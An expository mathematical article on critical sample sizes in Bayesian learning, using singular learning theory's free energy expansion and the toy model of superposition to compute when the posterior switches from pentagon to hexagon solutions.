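# Critical sample sizes: when a Bayesian posterior switches from one solution to another

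## Phases, free energy and the running example

Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about a model's parameters with a probability distribution, called the prior before any data arrive and the posterior afterward. In textbook models, the posterior gradually narrows around one best parameter as data accumulate. In neural networks and many other models with hidden structure, the posterior can instead put most of its probability on one kind of solution and then, over a fairly narrow range of sample sizes, move to another kind in a different part of the parameter space. The sample size at which this switch happens is called a critical sample size.

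In a small network that compresses six inputs into two hidden units, the posterior can switch solutions when the number of data points changes, even if the network and prior stay fixed. Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, predicts the sample size at which this happens. With 300 data points, the theory puts nearly all of the posterior on solutions that ignore one or two of the six inputs. With 1,000, it puts most of the posterior on a solution that uses all six, and samples drawn from the posterior match this prediction. The switch occurs because adding data changes the balance between fit and complexity.

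### Likelihood, posterior and free energy

A model gives each data point x a probability p(x|w) that depends on the parameter w. The likelihood of w is the product of these probabilities over the whole sample. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior density φ(w), and rescaling so that the result integrates to one, gives the posterior. The rescaling constant is the integral of likelihood times prior over all parameters. Its name is the marginal likelihood, Z_n, and it equals the probability that the model gave to the sample before anyone had picked a parameter. The free energy is minus its logarithm:

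F_n = −log Z_n

The term comes from physics. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, Watanabe (2024) explains that minus the log-likelihood corresponds to the energy of a physical system and the posterior to its equilibrium state.

The sample size n is the number of independent data points behind the posterior, not the number of training steps. The loss L(w) is the expected negative log-likelihood per data point at the parameter w, and the empirical loss L_n(w) is its average over the sample. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−n·L_n(w))·φ(w), where φ is the prior. Because n multiplies the empirical loss in the exponent, a small difference in loss produces a large likelihood ratio when n is large. If one parameter's empirical loss is 0.02 lower than another's, its likelihood is about 7 times as high with 100 data points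 and several hundred million times as high with 1,000.

A solution with higher loss can still hold most of the posterior, because posterior mass is density times volume. If n is small enough, a mediocre solution that occupies a large volume of parameter space may outweigh an excellent one that occupies almost none.

A phase is a region of parameter space whose posterior mass is concentrated around one kind of solution. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) cover the parameter space with finitely many such regions and require the interior of each to contain a point with the lowest loss in that region. They say they use the word "rather loosely", and some looseness is unavoidable because someone has to decide which solutions count as the same kind. The free energy of phase α, F_α, is minus the logarithm of the integral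 for Z_n restricted to that phase's region. The share of the posterior in phase α is proportional to exp(−F_α), so lower free energy means more mass. The phase with the most mass at a given n is the dominant phase.

### Complexity as volume

The volume a solution occupies depends on how strictly we define a good parameter. Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at w exceeds the lowest attainable loss. The region where K(w) is at most ε shrinks as ε decreases, and the rate at which its volume shrinks is what matters.

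Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, works through two small cases. For K = w² on the interval from −1 to 1, the near-optimal set runs from −√ε to √ε, so its length is 2√ε. For K = a²b² on the square where a and b each run from −1 to 1, the loss is at its minimum along both axes, and the near-optimal set is a thickened cross with an area of order √ε·log(1/ε). For comparison, the near-optimal set of an ordinary two-dimensional bowl, K = a² + b², is a disc of area πε. At ε = 0.0001, the disc fills about 0.008% of the square and the cross about 5.6%, some 700 times as much, although both losses have two parameters.

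In general the prior volume of the near-optimal set behaves, for small ε, like a constant times

ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m is the multiplicity. For w², λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1, and the cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A smaller λ means good parameters are more plentiful. Researchers in singular learning theory call such a solution more degenerate, and also simpler, in the sense that specifying a parameter that works takes less information.

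*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of λ for a single solution as a complexity measure for neural networks. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) defines it in terms of volume, as the exponent measured within a small ball around the parameter. It also notes that the coefficient of a region is the smallest of the local coefficients inside it. The most degenerate of the region's best points therefore determines its coefficient.

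After n data points, the posterior density of a parameter with excess loss K has been multiplied by roughly exp(−nK) relative to that of the best parameter. This factor barely affects parameters with K well below 1/n, while those with K far above 1/n contribute almost nothing. The posterior therefore concentrates on the set where K is at most about 1/n, which has prior volume of order n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of this volume, λ log n − (m−1) log log n, is the complexity term in the free energy.

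A regular model has a single best parameter, and the loss curves upward from it in every direction. With d parameters, the near-optimal set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 whatever the data. The penalty is then (d/2) log n, the same as in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. Even if the loss had several separate minima of this kind, each would have the same penalty, so it would cancel when comparing them.

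Singular models are exceptions to the rule because different parameters can compute the same function. Levine's example is a network in which one column of a weight matrix is zero, so the matching row of the preceding matrix can change without affecting the output. Directions like these reduce λ below d/2, by different amounts in different parts of the parameter space. A model can contain phases whose complexity penalties grow at different rates only if λ varies in this way.

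### The free energy expansion

Watanabe turned this volume argument into a theorem. If w₀ is a parameter with the lowest loss, then as n grows

F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1)

where the last term is random but stays bounded in probability. The first term measures fit and grows in proportion to n. The second measures complexity and grows much more slowly.

The theorem assumes independent draws from one true distribution, which the model need not be able to represent exactly. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) lists the other conditions. The log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the model must be an analytic function of the parameters (one that a convergent power series describes near each point), with some control over its size. The parameter set must be closed and bounded, with a boundary defined by finitely many analytic inequalities,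 and the prior must be smooth and positive on it. The last condition, relatively finite variance, requires the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio between w₀ and any other parameter w to be at most a fixed multiple of K(w). This implies that all the best parameters give the same predictions. Watanabe warns that the free energy behaves differently as n grows when this condition fails.

The theorem also applies to one phase at a time, provided the conditions hold within that region. The lowest loss in the region, L_α, then takes the place of the global minimum, and the region's own λ_α and m_α replace the global values. Chen and colleagues simplify the result to

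F_α ≈ n·L_α + λ_α log n + c_α

The constant term c_α absorbs the effect of the prior, the bounded remainder and the log log n term. Treating log log n as constant is harmless over the range that matters here, n = 300 to n = 1,000, where it rises only from 1.74 to 1.93. The formula also uses the expected loss where the theorem has the empirical loss, so a particular sample can shift the actual balance between phases somewhat. More fundamentally, the theorem describes the limit of large n, while a switch happens at some finite n. Chen and colleagues accept that theory alone may not establish whether the formula is accurate there.

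Posterior masses add, so the free energies of the phases combine through the sum

F_n = −log Σ exp(−F_α)

Watanabe shows that with N phases, F_n lies between the lowest F_α minus log N and the lowest F_α. For four phases log N is only 1.39, so F_n is close to the lowest F_α. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the other regions as making "exponentially suppressed contributions". A phase whose free energy is 5 units above the lowest has less than 1% of the posterior mass of the phase with the lowest.

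Suppose now that phase α has the smaller λ and phase β the lower loss. At small n the λ log n terms can keep α ahead. The loss terms grow faster, and eventually β overtakes. The idea goes back to section 7.6 of Watanabe's 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, and it is by now a standard description of Bayesian learning in this literature: *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) presents learning as selection between "internal models" as the dataset grows. Chen and colleagues supplied the explicit definition. They rank the phases by free energy at each n and define a critical sample size as the n at which two phases swap places in the ranking. Any such swap is a local switch, even between two phases that hold almost no mass. A global switch changes the dominant phase. (Their own term is "phase transition".)

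### A network with polygon solutions

Nobody can write down the phases of most networks, let alone their learning coefficients, but the toy model of superposition is an exception. Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to study how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. It does this by giving the features slightly overlapping directions, which causes some interference between them.

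The version here has six inputs and two hidden dimensions. Each data point has one non-zero input, which the data source picks at random from the six and sets to a value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the input by a 2 × 6 matrix W, which leaves two numbers, and then tries to recover all six inputs from those two:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The vector b holds six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model has 18 parameters, 12 in W and 6 in b. Chen and colleagues give each parameter an independent standard normal prior and use a Gaussian likelihood, so the loss is the mean squared error of the reconstruction, up to constants.

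Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. When input i is active, output j responds to the overlap between arrows i and j, so arrows less than 90 degrees apart interfere. Four arrows at right angles do not interfere, but they leave two inputs without an arrow. Five arrows have to sit 72 degrees apart and six arrows 60 degrees apart. Negative biases then cancel part of the overlap, but they also wipe out weak genuine signals.

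Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the loss and proved that regular polygons of this kind are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. They list 18 families for this network, and the running example uses four of them. The number in each name is how many corners the polygon has. A plus sign means that one input without an arrow has a positive bias of 1/12, which is the input's average value, so the network always outputs the average for that input. This lowers the loss by (1/12)², or about 0.007, which is the gap between 5 and 5+ in the table.

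| Solution | Learning coefficient λ | Loss L | Prior term c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4+ | about 5 (estimated) | 0.10417 | 2.003 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.624 |
| 5+ | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.628 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.378 |

For the last three solutions, λ can be found by counting. The set of equally good parameters around each of them is smooth, so λ is half the number of directions that lead off the set. Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the output, which leaves 17 of the 18 directions and gives λ = 8.5. The pentagon has three more free directions, one for its sixth bias and two for its sixth arrow. The bias can take any negative value, and as long as it is negative enough, the arrow can move around near zero without affecting the output. That leaves 14 directions, so λ = 7. Going from 5 to 6 fixes all three, which adds 3/2 to λ. The 5+ solution also fixes them, with the bias at exactly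 1/12 and the arrow at exactly zero, so it has the same λ as the hexagon but a noticeably higher loss.

The value for 4+ is much less certain. Perpendicular arrows with zero bias sit at the kink of the ReLU, where the loss is not analytic, and Chen and colleagues have no theoretical coefficient for the four-cornered solutions of this network. In one calculation they assume that λ increases by 2 from 4+ to 5, which implies λ = 5 for 4+. Their direct numerical estimate is 5.76, with a standard deviation of 1.53. The same estimator was 0.5 to 1.4 too high on the three solutions with known coefficients, so 5 is plausible but not precise.

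The prior term is half the squared length of the parameter vector, which is the penalty a standard normal prior puts on distance from the origin. The hexagon has the largest prior term because it needs six long arrows and large biases. The figures for 5 and 4+ are lower bounds, because a bias that can take any negative value can only add to the length. Using the prior term as the whole of c is an assumption. Chen and colleagues say that the constant and lower-order terms are not well understood, and they suppose that the prior makes the leading contribution.

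The loss column lists the mean squared error, without the factor of one half in the exponent of Chen and colleagues' Gaussian likelihood. Including that factor would halve every entry and more than double the sample size at which the hexagon overtakes the pentagon. Chen and colleagues use the full values in the free energy formula, and the figures below do the same.

At n = 300 the formula gives free energies of 61.8 for 4+, 64.2 for 5, 69.3 for 6 and 70.7 for 5+. The solutions with four and five corners have the lowest values, but their order depends on the uncertain coefficient. If it is 5.76 instead of 5, the free energy of 4+ rises to 66.1 and the pentagon has the lowest. At n = 1,000 the hexagon has the lowest free energy, at 113.3, compared with 120.7 for 5, 124.1 for 5+ and 140.7 for 4+. The curves for the pentagon and the hexagon therefore cross somewhere between the two sample sizes.

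## Calculating the critical sample size

Two phases hold equal posterior mass at the sample size where their free energy curves cross. Setting n·L_α + λ_α log n + c_α equal to n·L_β + λ_β log n + c_β and collecting terms gives the switch equation:

n·ΔL = Δλ·log n + Δc

The left side is the improvement in fit over the whole sample when the posterior moves from phase α to phase β, with ΔL = L_α − L_β. The right side is the extra complexity, with Δλ = λ_β − λ_α, plus the difference in constant terms, Δc = c_β − c_α. Phase β has more mass than α whenever the left side is larger.

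The sign of ΔL differs between papers. Chen and colleagues subtract the losses in the other order, so their ΔL is negative for an ordinary switch and their equation is n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc = 0. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* uses the same convention and gives the condition for β to lead as log(n)/n < −ΔL/Δλ, without the lower-order terms. The minus sign disappears when ΔL is positive, as it is here.

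### When a switch exists

Let β be the phase with the lower loss, so that ΔL is positive. Since n grows faster than log n, β has the higher posterior probability once n is large enough. The posterior therefore switches from α to β if α has the higher probability at some smaller n.

Take the usual case first, where β is also more complex and Δλ is positive. The log-odds of β against α are n·ΔL − Δλ·log n − Δc. As n increases they fall until n reaches the ratio r = Δλ/ΔL, and then they rise without limit. Their lowest value is Δλ·(1 − log r) − Δc, so α leads somewhere only if

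Δc > Δλ·(1 − log r)

When r is larger than e (about 2.72), the right side is negative, and any Δc of zero or more guarantees a switch. In realistic cases, r is nearly always larger than e. With Δλ = 1.5, r falls below e only if ΔL exceeds 0.55, and the largest loss among the four polygon solutions is 0.104. A strongly negative Δc can still remove the switch, because β then starts so far ahead that α never leads. For the pentagon and the hexagon, Δc would have to be below −4.9 to remove it.

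If the two phases have the same learning coefficient, the logarithmic terms cancel and n = Δc/ΔL. This happens with 5+ and 6, which both have λ = 8.5. The hexagon's loss is lower by 0.01361 and its prior term is higher by 2.75, so it overtakes 5+ at about n = 202. Below that size, the posterior favors 5+ only because its prior term is lower.

Phase β can also be both more accurate and simpler (Δλ < 0). The posterior can then favor α only if Δc is positive, for instance because β's parameters lie far from the origin, where the prior is low. If β also has the lower constant, the posterior favors β at every n, so there is no switch.

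In the remaining case, the two phases have equal loss (ΔL = 0) and the equation becomes Δλ·log n = −Δc. The posterior eventually concentrates on the simpler phase. If the more complex phase has the lower constant, the posterior favors it at first and switches to the simpler phase as data accumulate. *Influence Dynamics* calls this a "Type-B" transition and the usual change to lower loss and higher complexity "Type-A". The critical sample size for a Type-B transition is hard to predict because it depends exponentially on the difference in constants. If the simpler phase has a λ lower by 0.5 and a constant higher by 2.75, the switch occurs at n = e^5.5, or about 245. Raising its constant by one more unit moves the switch to about 1,800.

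### Solving without the constant term

With Δc = 0 the switch equation depends only on r:

n / log n = r

For n above 1, the left side falls from infinity to a minimum of e at n = e, then rises again. The equation therefore has no solution if r is less than e and two if r is greater than e, one on each side of n = e. For r = 10, the solutions are n = 1.12 and n = 35.8.

The larger solution is the critical sample size, and the smaller one, n = 1.12, is spurious. The smaller solution would mean that β has the higher posterior probability at n = 1, the lower at n = 2, and the higher again from n = 36. It appears because log n is zero at n = 1, so the complexity penalty vanishes and the phase with the lower loss is favored. The free energy formula describes large samples and is unreliable at such a small n.

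The critical sample size can be found with a pocket calculator by starting from n = r and repeatedly replacing n with r·log n. For r = 100, the sequence is 100, 460.5, 613.2, 641.9, 646.4, 647.1, and it settles at 647.3. Near the solution, each step divides the remaining error by about log n, so the sequence converges quickly when n is large. Near the spurious solution, log n is less than 1, so the same steps move away from it.

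There is also a closed form, which uses the Lambert function W. By definition W(x) is a number that gives x when multiplied by its own exponential: W·e^W = x. For x between −1/e and 0, two real numbers have this property, one between −1 and 0 and the other below −1. The usual notation for the lower one is W₋₁, and most numerical software can evaluate it. To use it, write u = log n, so that e^u = r·u. Rearranging gives (−u)·e^(−u) = −1/r, so −u is W(−1/r), and

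n = −r·W₋₁(−1/r)

The other branch of W gives the spurious solution.

| r = Δλ/ΔL | Critical sample size n | n/r |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 647 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 9,118 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 116,671 | 11.7 |

The last column gives log n, the slowly growing factor by which the obvious guess, n = r, is too low. The guess ignores the growth of the penalty with n.

The prior contributes almost nothing to the constant for the polygon solutions 5 and 5+, because their prior terms differ by only 0.003. Their r is 216, which puts the switch from 5 to 5+ at about n = 1,590. This switch is only local, since the hexagon already has much more posterior mass than either by then.

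### Adding the constant term

The constant fits into the same closed form. Dividing the switch equation by ΔL gives n = r·(log n + Δc/Δλ), and the sum in brackets equals the logarithm of n multiplied by e^(Δc/Δλ). The same substitution as before then gives

n = −r·W₋₁(−e^(−Δc/Δλ) / r)

for positive Δλ. The formula has a real value exactly when Δc is at least Δλ·(1 − log r), which is the existence condition again, with equality where the curves only touch. The iteration changes just as little: replace n with (Δλ·log n + Δc)/ΔL until it settles.

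For the switch from the pentagon to the hexagon, the table of solutions gives ΔL = 0.06874 − 0.04819 = 0.02055 and Δλ = 8.5 − 7 = 1.5, so r = 73. Without a constant, the switch occurs at n = 445. Chen and colleagues calculate Δc from the prior terms as 6.378 − 3.624 = 2.754, and get n = 601. At that sample size, the hexagon's better fit lowers its free energy by 601 × 0.02055 = 12.35 relative to the pentagon's. The complexity penalty offsets 9.60 of this reduction, and the constant offsets the other 2.75.

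The constant therefore delays this switch by about a third. Chen and colleagues divide the equation by log n to compare Δc/log n with Δλ. They estimate that the constant's part is roughly ten times smaller, though they add that the influence of constant terms "can be significant". Here Δc/log n is 0.43 and Δλ is 1.5, a ratio closer to a third than a tenth.

For the switch from 4+ to 5, ΔL is 0.03543, Δλ is about 2, and the prior terms differ by 1.62. The critical sample size is n = 327 without the prior difference and about 380 with it.

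### What the constant term contains

Nobody has a usable formula for the constant term of a general singular phase. Watanabe includes it in an error term of order log log n.

The constant can be written down when a phase is minimally singular, meaning that its best parameters form a smooth set M and the loss rises quadratically in every direction that leads off M. The pentagon, 5+ and the hexagon are all of this kind. There are 2λ directions leading off M, and in each of them the posterior is approximately a bell curve whose width is proportional to 1/√n. Integrating over these directions gives (2π/n)^λ divided by the square root of det H, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in those directions. What remains is an integral along M itself:

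F_α ≈ n·L_α + λ_α log n − λ_α log 2π − log ∫_M φ(v)·det H(v)^(−1/2) dv

This is Laplace's approximation, a standard way to estimate integrals with a sharp peak, adapted to a peak that extends along a surface. If the prior density φ and the curvature change little along M, the constant splits into separate parts:

c_α ≈ −log φ + ½ log det H − log(volume of M) − λ_α log 2π

A phase has a lower constant, and so more posterior mass, if the prior is high there, the loss has low curvature and M is large. Symmetric copies of a solution add to the phase's volume. For example, relabeling the six inputs turns one hexagon into another with the same loss, and the phase includes all of these hexagons.

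Earlier researchers applied Laplace's approximation to neural networks without this adaptation. They used a penalty of (d/2) log n and took the determinant over all d directions. Lau and colleagues object that some directions are flat, which makes the determinant zero and its logarithm undefined. They accept the approximation only for "a very benign type of degeneracy". In worse cases the multiplicity m can exceed 1, and the integral then has an extra factor of (log n)^(m−1). *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) includes this factor in the general form. It lowers the free energy of a phase with m = 2 by log log n, which is 1.86 at n = 601. The pentagon and the hexagon both have m = 1, so this term does not affect the comparison between them.

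Chen and colleagues include only the height of the prior in Δc. One can calculate the other parts of Δc for the switch from 5 to 6 with their exact loss formula.

| Part of Δc, pentagon to hexagon | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Height of the prior | +2.75 |
| Factors of 2π | −2.76 |
| Curvature | −3.23 |
| Volume along flat directions | −1.72 |
| Symmetric copies | +0.18 |
| Sum | −4.78 |

The factors of 2π contribute −1.5 × log 2π, which happens to cancel the prior's part almost exactly. Adding only these factors would return the prediction to 445. The curvature part is negative because the hexagon has three more curved directions than the pentagon, and the loss curves only weakly in some of them. For example, the hexagon's arrows can all lengthen together while the biases fall, with little increase in loss. The number of copies hardly matters, since there are 120 ways to arrange six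 labeled arrows around a hexagon, not counting rotations, and 144 ways to choose five inputs and arrange them around a pentagon.

The pentagon's sixth bias and sixth arrow are free, but they add little volume. The prior restricts the bias to an effective length of about 1.25, and the arrow can move only within an area of about 0.2 before it interferes with the other five. In these units, the product of the length and the area is less than 1, so its logarithm counts against the pentagon.

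With the full sum in place of 2.75, the switch moves to about n = 110, and Δc is only just above −4.94, the value below which there would be no switch. This is not a better prediction than 601, because the constants in the table are correct in the limit of large n, and 110 data points are far from that limit. For example, the loss rises gradually outside the flat area for the sixth arrow. Even at n = 600, the arrow can move nearly twice as far toward one of the others as the exactly flat area allows before the added loss raises the free energy by one unit. The pentagon therefore has more room at that sample size than its limiting constant implies, which raises the true Δc.

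Even so, two of the terms that Chen and colleagues leave out, the curvature and the factors of 2π, are each at least as large as the one they keep. In posterior samples, the switch happens at a sample size between 600 and 700, so the prior-only constant gives a good estimate for this network. But the derivation gives no reason to expect this accuracy, which may be partly luck.

The constant is also hard to measure. Watanabe (2013), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, showed how to estimate a free energy numerically without knowing the true distribution, by averaging the log-likelihood over a posterior flattened by raising the likelihood to the power 1/log n. The estimate has the same leading terms as the free energy, even when the model cannot represent the true distribution. Lau and colleagues adapt it to a single solution, and in their expansion the estimate has a random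 term on the scale of √(λ·log n/2). For the hexagon at n = 601 this is about 5, larger than any Δc one would want to measure.

### How errors move the answer

Small errors in the three inputs shift the critical sample size by an amount that follows from differentiating the switch equation. Writing δ for an error,

δn ≈ (log n·δ(Δλ) + δ(Δc) − n·δ(ΔL)) / (ΔL − Δλ/n)

The denominator is the rate at which the log-odds grow with n at the switch. When this rate is small, the two free energy curves cross at a shallow angle, so a small vertical shift in either curve moves the crossing a long way.

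For 5 to 6 the denominator is 0.01805, so each unit in the numerator is worth about 55 data points. The three inputs have quite different effects:

| Error in the input (5 to 6) | Shift in n |
|---|---|
| ΔL too high by 1% | 7 too low |
| Δc too high by 1 | 55 too high |
| Δλ too high by 0.5 | about 180 too high |

Miscounting a single flat direction changes Δλ by 0.5. Solving the equation again, rather than using the linear formula, gives n = 782 for Δλ = 2 and 429 for Δλ = 1, so exact coefficients are worth having. With only Chen and colleagues' numerical estimates of λ for the two polygons, 7.705 and 9.027, Δλ would be 1.32 and the predicted switch would move from 601 to about 539. The estimates are too high for both polygons, so part of the error cancels in the difference.

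The same cancellation gives some support for Δλ = 2 for the switch from 4+ to 5. Subtracting the estimate for 4+ from the estimate for the pentagon gives 1.94. Subtracting it from the pentagon's exact value of 7 gives only 1.24, which would move the switch from a sample size of 380 to 237. Using estimates for both seems better than mixing an estimate with an exact value, though the noise in the estimate for 4+ remains. Raising or lowering Δλ by one standard deviation of that estimate, 1.53, puts the switch between about 108 and about 700.

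The gap in loss, ΔL, is usually the best-known input, and here a closed formula gives it. However, the tabulated losses leave out the likelihood's factor of one half. Restoring it halves ΔL and, if the constant still includes only the prior, moves the switch from n = 601 to about 1,317. The critical sample size more than doubles because the larger n also raises the log n penalty. With all the constants included, it would exactly double, as it should when each data point carries half as much information. Halving the loss halves every second derivative, so the curvature term, which the prior-only constant omits, would lower Δc by Δλ·log 2, or 1.04, and cancel the increase in the log n penalty.

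Even with perfect values for all three inputs, the crossing would vary somewhat between datasets.

### An asymptotic formula at a finite sample size

The free energy expansion describes the limit of infinite sample size, where the phase with the lowest loss holds all the posterior mass and no switch can occur. The formula may therefore not be valid for predicting a crossing at a sample size of 601.

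The theorem does apply to each phase separately, however, and its error for a given phase depends on n and on the shape of the loss around that phase's best parameters, not on the other phases. The difference in loss, ΔL, affects only where the two curves cross. When ΔL is small, they cross at a large n, where both expansions may already be accurate, so the calculation is sound for phases with nearly equal losses. It gets worse as ΔL grows, because the crossing moves to a smaller n, where neither expansion may be accurate.

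How quickly a phase approaches its limit varies a lot. In a minimally singular phase the leading corrections to Laplace's approximation shrink in proportion to 1/n. Phases with multiplicity 2 are much slower. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) separates the limiting coefficient from the value that applies at a finite scale, and describes convergence in a toy model of this kind as "logarithmically slow". The thickened cross, K = a²b², makes a good example because its integral can be worked out. Its learning coefficient is 1/2, but the rate at which its free energy actually grows with log n is close to

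1/2 − 1/(log n + 1.96)

This is 0.39 at n = 1,000 and still only 0.44 at n = 1,000,000. Using the limiting λ in the switch equation and treating everything else as constant would overstate how fast such a phase's complexity penalty grows. Including the log log n term removes most of the error.

The learning coefficient also has a finite-sample version, called learning capacity. Lau and colleagues report that the researchers who proposed it found it level at very small and very large n, with a sharp transition in between. A single λ per phase would poorly describe a switch inside that transition.

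The formula's errors are larger at small n, and an error of a given size also shifts the critical sample size by a larger percentage there. For a switch with Δλ = 1.5 and Δc = 0, adding an error of 1 to Δc shifts the critical sample size by about 26% at n = 36, 12% at n = 647, 8% at n = 9,118 and 6% at n = 116,671. This effect shrinks slowly as n grows, but the relative effect of an error in the learning coefficients hardly shrinks at all. Overestimating Δλ by 10% raises the critical sample size by a little more than 10% even at the largest of these values of n.

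A large n does make it much easier to tell whether a switch exists at all. With Δλ = 1.5, a Δc of −2 is enough to remove the switch when r = 10, but it would take a Δc below −12 when r = 10,000. Chen and colleagues are likewise more confident in their transitions at large n, because these do not disappear when a coefficient or a constant changes slightly. They found the free energy curves inconclusive for two possible switches at low n, both among high-loss variants of the four-cornered solution.

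They also warn against reading much into the match between formula and samples below about n = 400. There the posterior is so spread out that many samples lie far from any known solution, and their phase is unclear. The predicted switch from 4+ to 5, at n = 380, falls just inside that range.

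## How the posterior mass divides around the switch

The posterior shifts from the pentagon to the hexagon over a range of sample sizes. The formula gives them equal shares at 601 data points, but the hexagon already has 14% at 501 and the pentagon still has 14% at 701. The free energies that determine the midpoint of the switch also determine its width.

### From free energies to posterior shares

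Let ℓ be the log-odds of β against α, n·ΔL − Δλ·log n − Δc. If all other phases have negligible mass, β's share of the posterior is the logistic function of ℓ:

share of β = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

This gives 50% at ℓ = 0, 73% at ℓ = 1, 90% at ℓ = 2.2 and 99% at ℓ = 4.6. An error of one unit in the constant term turns an even split into a 73% to 27% split.

With more than two phases, a phase's share is its own e^(−F) divided by the sum of e^(−F) over all phases, a formula known as the softmax. Chen and colleagues draw their theoretical curves this way. Adding a phase to the sum lowers every other share but leaves the ratio between any two of them unchanged, so the critical sample size of a pair does not depend on what else is in the sum. The four solutions of the running example, with λ = 5 for 4+, divide the posterior as follows:

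| n | 4+ | 5 | 5+ | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 92% | 8% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 400 | 35% | 63% | under 1% | 2% |
| 500 | 2% | 84% | under 1% | 14% |
| 600 | under 1% | 50% | under 1% | 49% |
| 800 | under 1% | 3% | under 1% | 97% |
| 1,000 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

The pentagon's share of the posterior peaks at about 86% near n = 475, because the hexagon's share starts to grow before that of 4+ has disappeared. The 5+ solution never has more than 0.3%. If the coefficient of 4+ is 5.76 instead of 5, the shares at n = 300 become 13% for 4+ and 87% for the pentagon.

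### The width of a switch

The width of the transition depends on how fast the log-odds grow with n. Their slope is ΔL − Δλ/n, or 0.01805 at the switch from 5 to 6. When the posterior mass is evenly split, the hexagon's share grows at a quarter of that rate, or about 0.45 percentage points per data point.

For β's share to rise from 10% to 90%, the log-odds have to rise from −log 9 to log 9, a distance of 4.39. If the slope stays roughly constant over this range,

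width ≈ 4.39 / (ΔL − Δλ/n)

For the switch from 5 to 6, the width is about 243 data points. Solving for the two ends directly gives 10% at n = 477 and 90% at n = 721, a width of about 244.

When Δc = 0, ΔL equals Δλ·log n/n at the switch. Substituting this into the slope gives the width as a fraction of the critical sample size:

width / n ≈ 4.39 / (Δλ·(log n − 1))

| Δλ | Relative width, switch at n = 1,000 | Relative width, switch at n = 1,000,000 |
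|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 23% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 0.74% | 0.34% |

Making Δλ ten times larger divides the relative width by ten, while making the critical sample size a thousand times larger only about halves it, so a switch is sharp only when the two solutions differ greatly in complexity. A positive Δc also narrows the switch a little, because it adds to the denominator. For the switch from 5 to 6, it reduces the relative width from 57% to 40%.

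If Δλ is very small, the width may not exist. For example, with Δλ = 0.5 and ΔL = 0.005, the log-odds never fall below −1.8, so β has at least 14% of the posterior mass at every sample size.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* uses the same division of mass to look for transitions. It treats the posterior near a switch as a mixture of two phases and calculates the covariance between the losses on two data points. The part of this covariance that comes from the difference between the phases is the product of the two phases' shares, the difference in their average loss on the first point, and the same difference on the second. The product of the shares is 0.25 at an even split and 0.09 when one phase has 90%, so this part of the covariance rises and falls over the same range of n as the switch. It is largest for the data points on which the phases' average losses differ most.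 For the pentagon and the hexagon, these are mostly the points that activate the input the pentagon ignores.

### Why datasets switch at different sizes

The calculation so far uses expected losses, but the posterior depends on the empirical losses of one particular dataset. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, accordingly write the log-odds with the difference in empirical loss. Multiplied by n, this difference is a sum over the data points, and each point contributes the log of the ratio between the probabilities that β's and α's best parameters give it. The contributions are independent, with mean ΔL and some standard deviation s. Their sum therefore has mean n·ΔL and standard deviation s·√n, and by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal:

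ℓ ≈ n·ΔL + s·√n·Z − Δλ·log n − Δc

Here Z is a standard normal variable whose value depends on the dataset. At the critical sample size the other terms cancel, leaving only s·√n·Z, so the posterior has already switched if Z is positive but not if it is negative. A change of one standard deviation in Z shifts the sample size at which the switch happens by roughly s·√n divided by the slope.

The posterior for a given dataset can have substantial mass in both phases, or it can sit almost entirely in one phase, with the phase varying between datasets.

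For the switch from 5 to 6, s can be calculated from the reconstruction errors. When input 6 is active, the hexagon's squared error is on average 0.285 lower than that of a pentagon that ignores this input. When one of the other five inputs is active, the pentagon's error is lower by 0.032, because its arrows interfere less. Since a sixth of the data points activate input 6, the hexagon's average gain is 0.0206, but the standard deviation from point to point is 0.17, about eight times as large.

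At n = 601 this gives the log-odds a standard deviation of 4.2, which corresponds to about 230 data points. About 80% of datasets would switch between roughly n = 360 and n = 970. For comparison, in a dataset with Z = 0, the hexagon's share rises from 10% to 90% between n = 477 and n = 721. The switch comes late in samples where input 6 happens to be rare or weak.

Increasing Δλ also reduces this scatter, but more slowly than it narrows each dataset's own switch. If β is close to the true distribution and α is fairly close, s² is about 2·ΔL. With Δc = 0, the standard deviation of the switching point is about √(2·Δλ·log n)/(Δλ·(log n − 1)) as a fraction of n. For Δλ = 100 and a critical sample size of 1,000, this standard deviation is 6.3%, while the switch in any one dataset has a width of 0.74%.

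Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, consider two models without free parameters that become more alike as n grows, so that the mean of the total log-likelihood ratio stays comparable to its standard deviation. They prove that one model's share of the posterior then tends to either 0 or 1. The probability that it tends to 1 is Φ(mean/standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An even split becomes increasingly rare because it requires log-odds within a few units of zero, and the spread of the log-odds grows in proportion to √n.

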